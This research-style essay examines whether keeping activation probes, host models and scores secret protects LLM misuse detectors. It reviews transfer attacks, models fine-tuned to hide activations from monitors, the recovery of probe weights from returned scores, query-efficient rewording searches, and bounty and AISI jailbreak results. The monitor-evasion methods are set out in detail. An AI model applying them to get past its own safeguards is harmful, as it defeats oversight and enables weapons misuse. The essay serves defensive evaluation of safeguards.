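The transfer test gave the attacker advantages that an API user would not have. In each pair, the practice detector and the target detector shared a host model and training data, so they were more alike than a real attacker's practice detector and its target would probably be. The attacker also had the host model's weights.

The inputs were lists of numbers, not text. The researchers fed them directly into the model in place of the vectors it normally looks up for each token, which an ordinary API does not allow. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also found that such inputs work on the model they were made for but hardly at all on others.

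Bailey and colleagues fooled probes with real text, but it was harder. The attacker needed to see the probe's score and the host model's output probabilities, and had to make a separate input for each of 20 harmful requests. These inputs partly evaded every probe but did not fully evade the generation-based ones, and they produced harmful answers less often. The researchers looked for a single piece of text that would work on any request but did not find one. The results in the transfer table all come from the non-text inputs, so they don't show how well text that fools one probe would fool another.

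The transfer test also did not vary the training data, the layers or the seed. Other experiments provide some indirect evidence about data and layers.

**Training data.** In one experiment, the attacker fine-tuned the host model to hide harmful requests from a logistic probe. A model that fooled a probe trained on one set of examples did not necessarily fool a probe trained on another, because the direction for harmfulness differed slightly between the two sets. Bailey and colleagues overcame this by training the model against many probes at once.

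The effect of a slight difference is surprising, since in the example above an attacker needs only a quarter more movement at a cosine of 0.8. The likely reason is that the example assumes a shift straight along the stand-in's direction. A search for any shift that lowers one probe's score can find one that exploits that probe's peculiarities and may not affect a similar probe. An attacker who prepares against a range of probes is less likely to end up with such a shift.

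Private training examples may therefore protect a probe better than secret weights do, because someone with only public examples may find a different direction. How different is hard to predict, since the two sets in this experiment were similar and a developer's private attacks could differ much more from the public collections. Tsatsos found that thresholds transferred poorly from one public collection to another, which also suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot.

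**Layers.** An attacker who does not know which layer a probe uses can try to fool probes at all of them. Bailey and colleagues first tested this on an image classifier with 52 linear probes attached at different depths. Images altered only to change the classifier's final answer also misled the probes in late layers, but those in early and middle layers often still identified the image correctly. Transfer between layers was therefore incomplete, but the attacker didn't need it, because targeting all the probes together reduced the accuracy of most of them to zero.

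However, evading probes on every layer can make the model worse at its task. Bailey and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, using probes that had to detect whether the model was writing SQL, the language of database queries. They evaded probes on more and more layers and ran the resulting queries on a real database. The more layers they covered, the fewer queries were correct, a loss of performance they call an "obfuscation tax". For the logistic probe, the correlation between the number of layers and the share of correct queries was between −0.88 and −0.70, while recall showed no clear trend.

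Keeping the layer secret could thus make an attacker lose more performance than they otherwise would. But a developer can get the same effect openly by using every layer, as Anthropic did in its experiments, and then has no choice of layer to keep secret. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond SQL. Llama 3 kept giving harmful answers about 90% of the time under attack, although the grading measured whether an answer was harmful and helpful rather than whether a complicated piece of work was correct.

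Detectors of very different kinds seem to share fewer weaknesses than probes do. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) tests several detectors against several attacks. One detector summarises activations by the few directions in which they vary most, and under one attack its accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%. Another, built on a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild activations, stayed at 100% on four of the five models. A combined system that raised an alarm whenever any detector did was almost perfectly accurate. These results agree with the gap between probes and anomaly detectors on Llama 3. However, a combined system also adds up the false alarms of its detectors, which would matter on real traffic.

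### Models trained to evade monitors

Some of the strongest evidence of transfer comes from fine-tuned host models. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model could hide its activations from monitors that were not used in its training, although non-linear probes and combinations of probes on several layers were harder to evade. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), fine-tuned models learned to evade unseen monitors of the same design as the training monitor, but not monitors that used attention or took the highest score among the tokens. An API user, however, can choose the host model's input but cannot retrain the model to represent harmful requests differently.

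## Does it matter that the host model is hidden too?

Anyone can download Llama 3, so the attackers in those experiments could compute the activations that the target probes read. An outsider who targets Claude or Gemini can't do this, because Anthropic and Google keep the host model's weights private as well as the probe's.

### What an outsider can still do

Suppose two companies each run a secret probe behind a text-only API. One uses an open-weight host model, which anyone can download, and the other uses a closed one. The table compares what an outsider can do against each probe before sending any queries.

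| Step | Open host | Closed host |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the activations for a prompt | Yes, on a private copy | No |
| Train a stand-in probe | On the same activations the hidden probe reads | Only on a different model's activations |
| Check that an input fools the stand-in and still gets a harmful answer | Yes | Only on the different model |
| Expect the input to fool the real system | If the two probes have similar weaknesses | If the two probes and the two host models all react to the text in similar ways |

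The earlier argument from geometry fails for the closed host, because it compares two probes that read the same layer of the same model.

Preparing against many probes at once still helps an attacker when the host model is closed, but less than when it is open. An attacker can cover most of the plausible layers and training sets for an open host, but with a closed one they also have to cover the plausible host models, and they can't privately check whether the real one resembles any of them.

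An outsider could learn a little about a closed host model's hidden activations from its refusals. Mishra and colleagues found that readings taken just before the answer largely tracked whether the model would refuse, and any customer can see a refusal. But each observation requires a query that the developer can log, and a probe trained on jailbreaks that the host model answered would presumably track refusals less closely.

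### Why a probe works on only one model

Two models can hold the same information in different entries of their activations. In the toy example from earlier, the request for malicious software had the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.8), and the probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and offset −1 scored it 0.90. Suppose a second model computes the same three numbers but stores them in the order (0.8, 1.5, 0.2). A probe with its weights in the matching order, (0.5, 2, −1), also gives 0.90. The original probe gives 0.31 on the second model, the same score it gave the soup recipe.

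Real models differ by more than a change of order, because one entry in one model can correspond to a mixture of thousands in another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* works through a more general case, in which two models compute identical scores from different activations. If a is the first model's activation and w its probe, the second model has

a′ = Q⁻¹a and w′ = Qᵀw, so w′·a′ = w·a

where Q is any invertible matrix. Every text gets the same score from both probes, so a text that fools one also fools the other. An attacker who adds a fixed shift δ directly to the activations gets a different result. The shift changes the first raw score by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), and these are usually unrelated.

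If Q is a random rotation, the shift works no better on the second model than a shift in a random direction. For a shift with 4,096 entries, the paper's formula gives a chance below three in a billion that it has at least a tenth of the best shift's effect, positive or negative.

The researchers acknowledge that real models may differ by more than a rotation. A rotation may still be a fair approximation in the right coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares directions for individual words across 56 pairs of language models from different families, using coordinates based on how activations affect the output. In late layers, a rotation matched or beat a more flexible linear map in 49 of the 56 pairs.

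Ordinary probes also fail in practice when moved to another model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) swapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same activation width.

### Translating a probe

Someone who has both models can translate a probe from one to the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral text through two models and fitted a matrix M that predicts model A's activations from model B's. Since a_A ≈ M·a_B plus a constant, the translated probe is

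w_B = Mᵀ w_A

Across three models from different families, the translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. These probes detected truthfulness and sentiment, not misuse. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had already used learned linear maps to move probes between two much smaller models.

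Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They describe each text by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred reference texts. Two models may use different coordinates and still agree on which texts are close together, so a probe trained on the angles can work on both. Their safety probes predicted whether a separate classifier would call the model's answer unsafe:

| Host model | AUROC on BeaverTails | AUROC on Toxic-chat |
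|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the host itself | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Probe moved within a pool of six models | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Moved to OLMo-3-7B | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Moved to Gemma-3-12B | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| Moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5% | 66.9% |

The first two rows are averages over the pool, and the last three models come from families outside it. Their BeaverTails figures are noisy because these newer models gave few unsafe answers. Even so, the results suggest that success within one group of models does not reliably predict success outside it. Recall at a fixed false positive rate also fell more than AUROC did.

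Both methods need activations from the target model, so a developer can use them to transfer a probe from an old host model to a new one, but an outsider can't use them to transfer a stand-in probe to Claude. The outsider might instead hope that models that represent harmful requests in similar ways also react similarly to the same text. The translation results offer some support for this on ordinary text, but the experiments didn't include inputs made to fool a probe.

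### Do attacks cross between models?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* tests attacks made of text separately from attacks made of raw vectors. The researchers sorted eight open language models into three groups by activation width, so that the same vectors would fit every model in a group. They attacked each model five times with learned vectors in place of text. The attacks worked to varying degrees on the models they were made for and almost never on the others.

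The same kind of attack did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, saved at different stages of fine-tuning on three datasets. Two versions' activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

Text transferred much better, although unevenly. The researchers prepared jailbreak text on two models at a time from a set of 16 that accept both images and text, then tried it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that it was higher on models built from the same language model. For the eight text-only language models, the text half of the comparison came from earlier published work, not a matched experiment.

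Similarity between models seems to explain some of the variation in how well jailbreaks transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measures how often two models place the same prompts close together, across 380 pairings of 20 open models. Strong jailbreaks transferred between some dissimilar models, but no pair of very similar models had low transfer. An outsider can't measure this similarity for a closed model, so they can't use it to pick the best model to practise on.

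Keeping a model closed does not by itself stop attacks developed on other models from working against it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that inputs prepared on an open vision-language model fooled GPT-5 in 93% of cases when the attackers did not query GPT-5, and in 97% when they did.

These results cover only the host model's behavior. An attacker who faces a probe must use the same input to get a harmful answer and keep the probe's score low, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. On Llama 3, the better probes still caught most of the ordinary jailbreaks that worked on the host model, and text made to fool both the model and the probe was less reliable. In an attack on a closed system, this less reliable text would also have to work on a host model other than the one it was made for.

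Two studies come closer to this problem. In *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026), prompts developed using a refusal probe on one open model also got other models to comply, but no probe monitored those models. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) shows that safety classifiers extracted from open models trained to refuse harmful requests can stand in for the originals. However, extracting one requires access to the model's weights.

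No published test appears to have tried inputs prepared elsewhere against a secret probe on a closed frontier model. The closest is Anthropic's testing of its own production system. Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. But the participants worked directly on the guarded system and had to beat the whole cascade. Their failure is good evidence that the cascade works, but it doesn't show how much hiding the probe or the host model contributed.

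Hiding the host model probably protects a probe more than hiding the probe's weights does. An outsider with access to the host model can train a substitute probe in an afternoon, but has no comparable way to replace the activations if the model is hidden. This judgement is based on how probes work, and a single well-designed transfer experiment could overturn it.

### What a new release does to old attacks

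When a developer trains a new host model from scratch, the old probe becomes useless, and the developer has to train a new one or translate the old one. Most updates are smaller, and the evidence on how much they disturb a probe is mixed.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of safety probe on two open models, altered the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by five points or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all the updates, the median harmfulness probe lost 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the difference between the two classes, but in a different part of their activation space.

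Updates that developers released publicly changed the ranking of prompts much less. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested 16 of them, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 points. The difference may be partly because Duan's probes covered six layers and included privacy probes that were weaker from the start, while Shire and Kim report results at one selected layer. Tsatsos also found that probes trained on base models remained usable on fine-tuned versions of those models.

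The threshold was less stable. Shire and Kim set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but after one model update it flagged 15% of them, even though harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones about as reliably as before. Scoring a stored set of harmless prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold fixed this without any new labels.

These results suggest that an attack prepared before the update has a good chance of still working afterwards. If the old probe still ranks prompts correctly, the direction it reads has probably not moved far, and an input that scored low before may score low again. An upward shift in scores could block an input that had only just passed, but it would also block many harmless requests, and resetting the threshold would undo both effects. The transfer among the 13 Llama versions also suggests that attacks may survive an update. However, none of these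 studies tested whether inputs that fooled a probe before an update also fool a retrained probe afterwards, which is what a developer would need to know.

A developer could try to move the direction deliberately. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained host models to lower a probe's score and kept refitting the probe as the model changed. The refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, while a probe left unchanged stopped working. By the earlier arithmetic, a 90-degree turn would make an attacker's old stand-in nearly useless as a guide to the new probe. But ordinary releases don't involve this kind of training, and a text that evaded the old probe might still evade the new one for other reasons.

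If the host model is open, an outsider can download the new version and immediately train another stand-in probe on it. Outsiders can't do this with a closed host, so they have to send an old input to find out whether it still works.

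## What does hiding the score change?

Outsiders who can't compute a closed model's activations have to test inputs on the real system, and how much they learn from each test depends on what the system returns. Most services don't return a score, which makes it much harder to improve an input step by step. However, an attacker may need only one input to get through, and other details in the response can partly replace the score.

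### Why a score guides a search

Suppose a request scores 0.99 on a probe whose threshold is 0.7. The outsider rewords it, and the score falls to 0.95. If they can see the scores, they know the rewording helped and can build on it, but if they can see only the decisions, they see two blocks, just as they would if the rewording had raised the score to 0.999.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.95 is larger than it looks, because the sigmoid squeezes high scores together. In logits, the score fell from 4.60 to 2.94, and the threshold is 0.85, so the rewording covered 44% of the distance to passing. An outsider who saw only the decision would have no reason to keep the rewording, because the input was still flagged.

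Gains like this add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose a request has a logit of 4, the system blocks anything above 0, and the logits of rewordings follow a bell curve centered on the original's logit, with a standard deviation of 1. About one rewording in 31,600 would pass, so an outsider who saw only decisions and tried rewordings at random would need about 31,600 queries on average. An outsider who saw scores could try 21 rewordings and keep the one with the lowest logit, about 2.1 on average. Rewording that one 21 times would bring the lowest logit to about 0.2, and a third round would bring it to about −1.7, which is low enough to pass after a total of 63 queries.

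Rewording would work less well in practice, because changes that lower the score often weaken the request too, and the gains would probably shrink from one round to the next. Still, the example shows that a score helps the outsider mainly because they learn something from inputs that fail.

An outsider who sees only the system's decisions struggles mostly at the start, when it blocks everything they try. The decisions become more useful near the threshold, where a small change can flip the result.

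A system that scores a model's answers may also reveal a rough score through its decisions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the system might block a prompt on one try and let it through on the next. The share of tries it blocks is then a crude substitute for the score. But by the usual statistical standards, it would take nearly 300 tries of each prompt to distinguish one that the system blocks 99% of the time from one it blocks 95% of the time. With access to the score, a few tries of each might be enough.

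### How much can one decision reveal?

Information theory sets a ceiling on what an outsider can learn from a decision. If they expect the system to block a query with probability p, the decision carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches one bit when a block and an acceptance are equally likely, and it falls steeply as blocks become more predictable.

| Chance of a block | Most information per decision | Decisions needed for 10 bits |
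|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 22 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 124 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 877 |

At a 99% block rate, each block gives the outsider only about 0.015 bits of information, because they expected it. An acceptance gives them 6.6 bits, but by then they may already have the answer they wanted.

These figures are maximums for a detector that returns only its decision. A policy label or the point where an answer stops can raise them, as discussed earlier for Claude's API.

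### Recovering a probe from its scores

Exact scores can give away a whole linear probe. If s is the score, undoing the sigmoid gives

w·x + b = ln(s / (1 − s))

For a known activation x, this is a linear equation whose unknowns are the d weights and the offset b. Solving for all of them takes d + 1 such equations, none of which follows from the others. The toy probe from earlier has three weights, so four scores are enough.

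| Activation | Score | Logit | What the outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | The offset is −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | The first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | The second weight is −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The third weight is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used returned scores to copy ordinary logistic regressions with up to 112 input features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. The largest took 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries has 4,097 unknowns, so copying it would take 4,097 scores, which would cost 41 cents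 at the same price per query.

An API user can't submit an activation such as (1, 0, 0), because the host model computes the activations from their text. But the equations work for any activations that are known and sufficiently varied, so the attack depends on whether the outsider has the host model. With an open host, they could run 4,097 varied texts through their own copy, get the hidden probe's score for each, and solve for the weights. Keeping the training data private would then no longer protect the probe, because the outsider wouldn't have to guess what the developer trained on. A developer who runs a secret probe on an open model therefore has a strong reason to hide its scores.

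If the host model were closed, an outsider would have the scores but not the activations that produced them. Each equation would then contain unknown activations as well as the unknown probe weights, and each new query would add more unknown activations. The outsider could still train a text classifier to imitate the scores, but it would only copy the system's behavior on the texts they had tried and might be wrong about others.

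More elaborate probes take more queries to copy. A linear probe on all 32 layers of a model with 4,096 entries per layer has 131,073 unknowns. Non-linear probes such as Google's selected design don't give linear equations, but that doesn't rule out copying them. Tramèr and colleagues copied small neural networks from their scores with better than 99.9% agreement, using about five queries per parameter.

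A developer who wanted to give customers some indication of risk could round the score. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect the copies they made of a related kind of classifier. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from decisions alone. Rounding would also do little against a step-by-step search, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is still visible at two decimal places. It would mainly hide progress on inputs that score above 0.995, which all round to 1.00.

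Removing the score altogether made copying more expensive without preventing it. The table gives the average number of queries that Tramèr and colleagues used.

| Model copied | With scores | With decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41, for a complete match | 827, for a match above 99%, or 2,050 with a more exact method |
| Small neural network | 5,410, for a match above 99.9% | 108,200, for a match of about 98% to 99% |

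If the number of decisions an attacker needs for logistic regression grew in proportion to the number of weights, a linear probe with 4,096 weights would take roughly 80,000 to 200,000 decisions. This crude extrapolation probably underestimates the number needed, because in most of these experiments the attacker could choose the classifier's inputs directly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the more exact method, from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), does not work unless the attacker has that control. Their own method did about as well when the service converted the inputs itself, but that conversion was a simple, known encoding of categories, while a closed language model's conversion of text to activations is neither simple nor known.

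### Evading a probe without copying it

An attacker who wants one harmful answer only needs an input that the probe accepts and that still gets the answer. Finding one is usually much easier than making a complete copy of the probe.

Lowd and Meek posed a version of this problem in 2005. An attacker wants to send an input that the classifier rejects, so they look for an accepted input as close to it as possible, using few queries. Without the closeness requirement, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could send something harmless, such as a soup recipe. For linear classifiers, Lowd and Meek first recovered the classifier and then used it to work out the best input.

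Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2012) that the first step is unnecessary. They search for the accepted input directly, and for linear classifiers one of their methods needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's. That method also works on a broader family of classifiers, in which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members). Mapping the boundary of such a classifier is hard in general, but the same team's earlier paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), reports that the number of queries needed to evade one grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

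The distinction between the two goals carries over to probes, as does the fact that one can be easy where the other is hard. The query estimate doesn't apply to them, because the methods search through a continuous space and there is no prompt exactly halfway between two other prompts. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the classifier stays the same during the search, and a developer can break that assumption by retraining the probe.

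An attacker can evade a probe while learning almost nothing about its weights. Suppose that one rewording in 1,000 gets past the probe and still produces a useful answer. An outsider who tries rewordings at random will need about 1,000 queries on average, however many weights the probe has. The decisions from those queries carry at most about 11 bits of information, while the weights of a linear probe with 4,096 entries take up about 65,000 bits. So a developer can't infer that a probe is still working from the fact that its weights are secret.

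An attacker can also build a rough copy of the detector and practise on it. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and colleagues, who built substitutes for neural networks. The substitutes agreed with the originals only about 80% of the time, but inputs made to fool them were still likely to fool the originals.

### Do attackers need fewer queries when they see more?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the attacker can see. They attacked seven language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, to get harmful answers, extract the developer's hidden instructions, or recover text they had made the model forget. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the model's logits as well cut this to about a hundred, and seeing its written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

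These logits are the model's scores for possible next tokens, not a detector's score, and none of the tests involved a probe. Even the attackers with the least access could read the model's answers. Because the wording of a refusal can show how close an attempt came to succeeding, they had more information than someone who sees only whether the system accepted or blocked a query.

The paper also presents a mathematical minimum for the number of queries N:

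N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate, and I is the average number of bits that what the attacker observes in one query reveals about what they want to know (the mutual information between the two).

This formula can't hold in general. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely, and one query reveals the answer without error. Then I is one bit, and one query is enough for any ε. But for ε = 1/1024 the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 1024 = 10 queries.

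Adding noise to the replies does not make hiding the score an effective defense. If each reply is wrong 10% of the time, independently, it carries 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries. A majority vote over nine replies to the same query is wrong less than 1 time in 1,024.

The mistake is in one step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin begin with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the information available. For a yes-or-no question it says that

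N·I ≥ H(T) − H(ε)

where H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the target T, at most one bit, and H(ε) is the entropy formula from earlier applied to the error rate. The attacker therefore never needs more than one bit in total. The proof then observes that H(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε) and concludes that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But H(ε) has a minus sign in front of it, so an upper limit on it gives only N·I > H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For small ε the right-hand side is negative, and the inequality rules out nothing.

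The same paper contains a sound version for a target with many possible values. If there are K equally likely possibilities, then

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

This is a counting argument. Picking one possibility out of K takes about log₂ K bits, and each query supplies only I bits. For example, an outsider trying to identify which of about a million (2²⁰) candidate probes a service uses, with a 1% chance of error, would need at least 19 decisions at one bit each, or at least 233 at 0.08 bits each. The paper's simpler formula follows from this one when K is large enough, but it fails when K is small, as it is for a jailbreak that either works or doesn't.

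Even the sound version of the counting argument limits only how quickly someone can identify something, such as a probe's weights. An attacker who wants to evade the probe is trying to find an input that passes, and can test each candidate by sending it. The argument doesn't bound how long that search takes.

The error in the proof does not affect the experiments. Among attacks that adjusted to the model's responses, doubling the estimated I roughly halved the number of queries. On a log-log plot, the slopes for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97, where exact halving would give −1. Attacks that did not adjust showed no such pattern, which makes sense because they ignore the extra information. This is decent evidence that attackers need fewer queries when they are shown more, but the same tenfold reduction may not apply to probe scores.

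### A test with a probe's score

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) directly tested whether seeing a probe's score helps an attacker. The probe read the first few tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to detect one family of jailbreaks. It caught 80% of standard attacks, but 65% when the attacker could see the score and picked the lowest-scoring of 21 variants. With score access, the share of attacks that produced harmful answers rose from 20% to 30%. A similar probe on Mistral-7B caught neither kind of attack, so that test could not show any effect of seeing the score.

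These figures no longer count as evidence. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra reports errors in the evaluation code and states that the paper's empirical results are "not supported". The figures would have been weak evidence anyway, because each percentage comes from 20 attacks. Catches fell from 16 to 13, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance almost half the time if the two true rates were equal.

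The experiment also didn't compare an attacker who sees scores with an equally determined one who sees only decisions, the comparison that would matter most to a developer. Bailey and colleagues' attacks with real text don't provide it either, because the attacker saw the probe's score.

Hiding the score doesn't stop an outsider from using the score of a stand-in probe. If inputs that evade the stand-in also tend to evade the hidden probe, the stand-in's score is nearly as good a guide as the real one. On an open host model, hiding the score keeps outsiders from solving for the weights but may do little to stop them from searching for inputs that evade the probe. It probably helps more on a closed host, where a stand-in is a much poorer guide.

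### Knowing which component blocked

A response can help an attacker a lot even if it doesn't include a score. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open-source set of safeguards around Qwen3-14B, a downloadable language model. The safeguards used language models that read text, rather than probes, to check both the request and the answer, with a separate classifier for each.

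On ClearHarm, a collection of plainly dangerous requests, the best version of these safeguards stopped every attempt by the strongest existing attack. The researchers then designed an attack for someone who could see which component had blocked each query but not the scores. The best of its four finished versions succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 attempts at each. The attack took 507 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. However, the researchers had set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could tolerate, so the defense was stricter than it would be in practice.

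Knowing which component blocked a request can greatly reduce the number of tries an outsider needs. Suppose a request must pass three components, and each lets through one rewording in 100, independently of the others. Only one rewording in a million passes all three, so an outsider who learns only that something blocked the request needs about a million tries. An outsider who also learns which component blocked it can work on one at a time, which takes about 100 tries each, or 300 altogether.

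Revealing which of three components blocked an input lets the attacker split one hard problem into three easy ones. Yet a response with four possible outcomes (an acceptance, or a block by one of the three components) carries at most two bits, compared with one for a bare decision. Developers should therefore be wary of judging what a response gives away by its bit count alone.

The arithmetic requires a change that gets past one component to keep working while the attacker deals with the next, and this is only partly true. McKenzie and colleagues found that the material needed to get past the classifiers made the inputs less effective at getting harmful answers from the host model. When they removed the classifiers, their attack did worse than an ordinary jailbreak.

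They also tested an attacker who couldn't see which component had blocked a request. This attacker prepared the attack on a practice set of safeguards built from a different model, then used it on the real set. It succeeded on 33% of the requests and took only 15 hours of computing. The researchers chose the most promising inputs by checking them against the target's individual components, so the paper's description of this as an attack without access to the target is slightly too strong. They argue that an attacker could instead choose inputs by testing them on the complete system, which would take more queries. The attack would have failed against a detector that checks answers while the model is still writing them, as Anthropic's probe does.

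The gap between 71% and 33% is only a rough guide to how much component-level feedback helps an attacker, because the two attackers also differed in other ways, including how much computing they used and what they practised on.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to reveal which component blocked a request. A refusal should look the same whether it comes from a classifier or the host model, and developers can do this by having the host model write the refusal in both cases. They report that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed the component and that users could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs. Claude's current API still distinguishes a classifier's block from other outcomes.

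Response times have to match as well. In the safeguards that McKenzie and colleagues studied, a request that fails the first check can get a response sooner than one that fails the last, so they suggest running every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it. This adds little computation when the system blocks few requests, since only those need the extra work. It works less well for a cascade, where responses are slower when the probe escalates a request to a second classifier. To make the other responses equally slow, the developer would have to run the second classifier on all traffic, which the cascade is designed to avoid, or add an artificial delay for every user.

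The same researchers recommend keeping models closely related to a safeguard model out of public releases and moderation APIs, which let customers check text for harmful content. For a probe, the equivalent would be to make sure that no other product, such as a moderation API built on the same probe, returns the score that the chatbot hides.

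## What has been achieved with accept-or-block answers alone?

Anthropic has paid outside testers to try to break its probe-based safeguards. They worked through the API, so they had roughly the access of an ordinary customer, and Cunningham and colleagues don't mention giving them scores. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. An automated search by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was more successful against other classifiers, although its only feedback was whether each query was blocked.

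### How Anthropic scored the attacks

Participants got eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had to find a single strategy that would produce detailed answers to all of them. For each question, language models wrote a checklist based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it met at least half as many items as that model's own answer did. A strategy that passed on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and the largest bounty was $35,000.

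The paper's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds if such a jailbreak must succeed on all eight questions. Under the earlier definition, which requires success on most of the questions, the high-risk vulnerability would count as one.

The checklists matter because an attack can get past the safeguards and still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while applying two attacks of a kind that had worked on an earlier system. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other.

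Anthropic ran similar bounties on three earlier systems, none of which used a probe.

| System | Detector | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Strategies that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One language model for requests, another for answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | One language model that reads the answer alongside the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
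| Two-stage cascade | A small language model, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production system | A probe, then a language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The probe-based system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. It also added the least computation, about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But its vulnerability rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single discovery. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates for all three earlier systems. If the probe-based system and the two-stage cascade were equally easy to break, a result at least this favorable to the probe-based system would occur about half the time. The same comparison with the last-generation system gives about 15%.

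Before the last two bounties, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants example questions with their checklists, and raised the rewards for strategies that worked on every question. The extra help and larger rewards should have made the later systems look weaker, so they don't explain the improvement, but the effect of the new questions is harder to guess.

### What the bounty missed

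Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. They don't name the experts. Several outside groups had access to Anthropic's safeguards around that time, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that British and American government testers examined several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

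The bounty on the cascade produced no such jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. The bounty on the probe-based system also produced none, but in about a third as many attempts, so it is weak evidence that a better-equipped attacker would fail. Still, the result suggests that the system stops most people who have a few dozen hours to spend.

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks without fooling the classifier. Keeping the probe's weights secret does not prevent these jailbreaks.

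The researchers also tested an experimental probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as against a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the attackers were presumably working against Anthropic's earlier classifiers and so had no feedback from this probe. The test therefore measures how well the probe catches attacks aimed at other classifiers, and an attacker who adapts to the probe could do much better.

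### An automated search with one bit per query

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated search that produced universal jailbreaks against two companies' classifiers. The search used only whether the classifier flagged each query, without access to any scores. UK AISI withheld some details of the method and did not release the code or the resulting attacks.

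The researchers tested the jailbreaks on biological misuse questions that the search had not used. Each answer's score came from a checklist of technical details.

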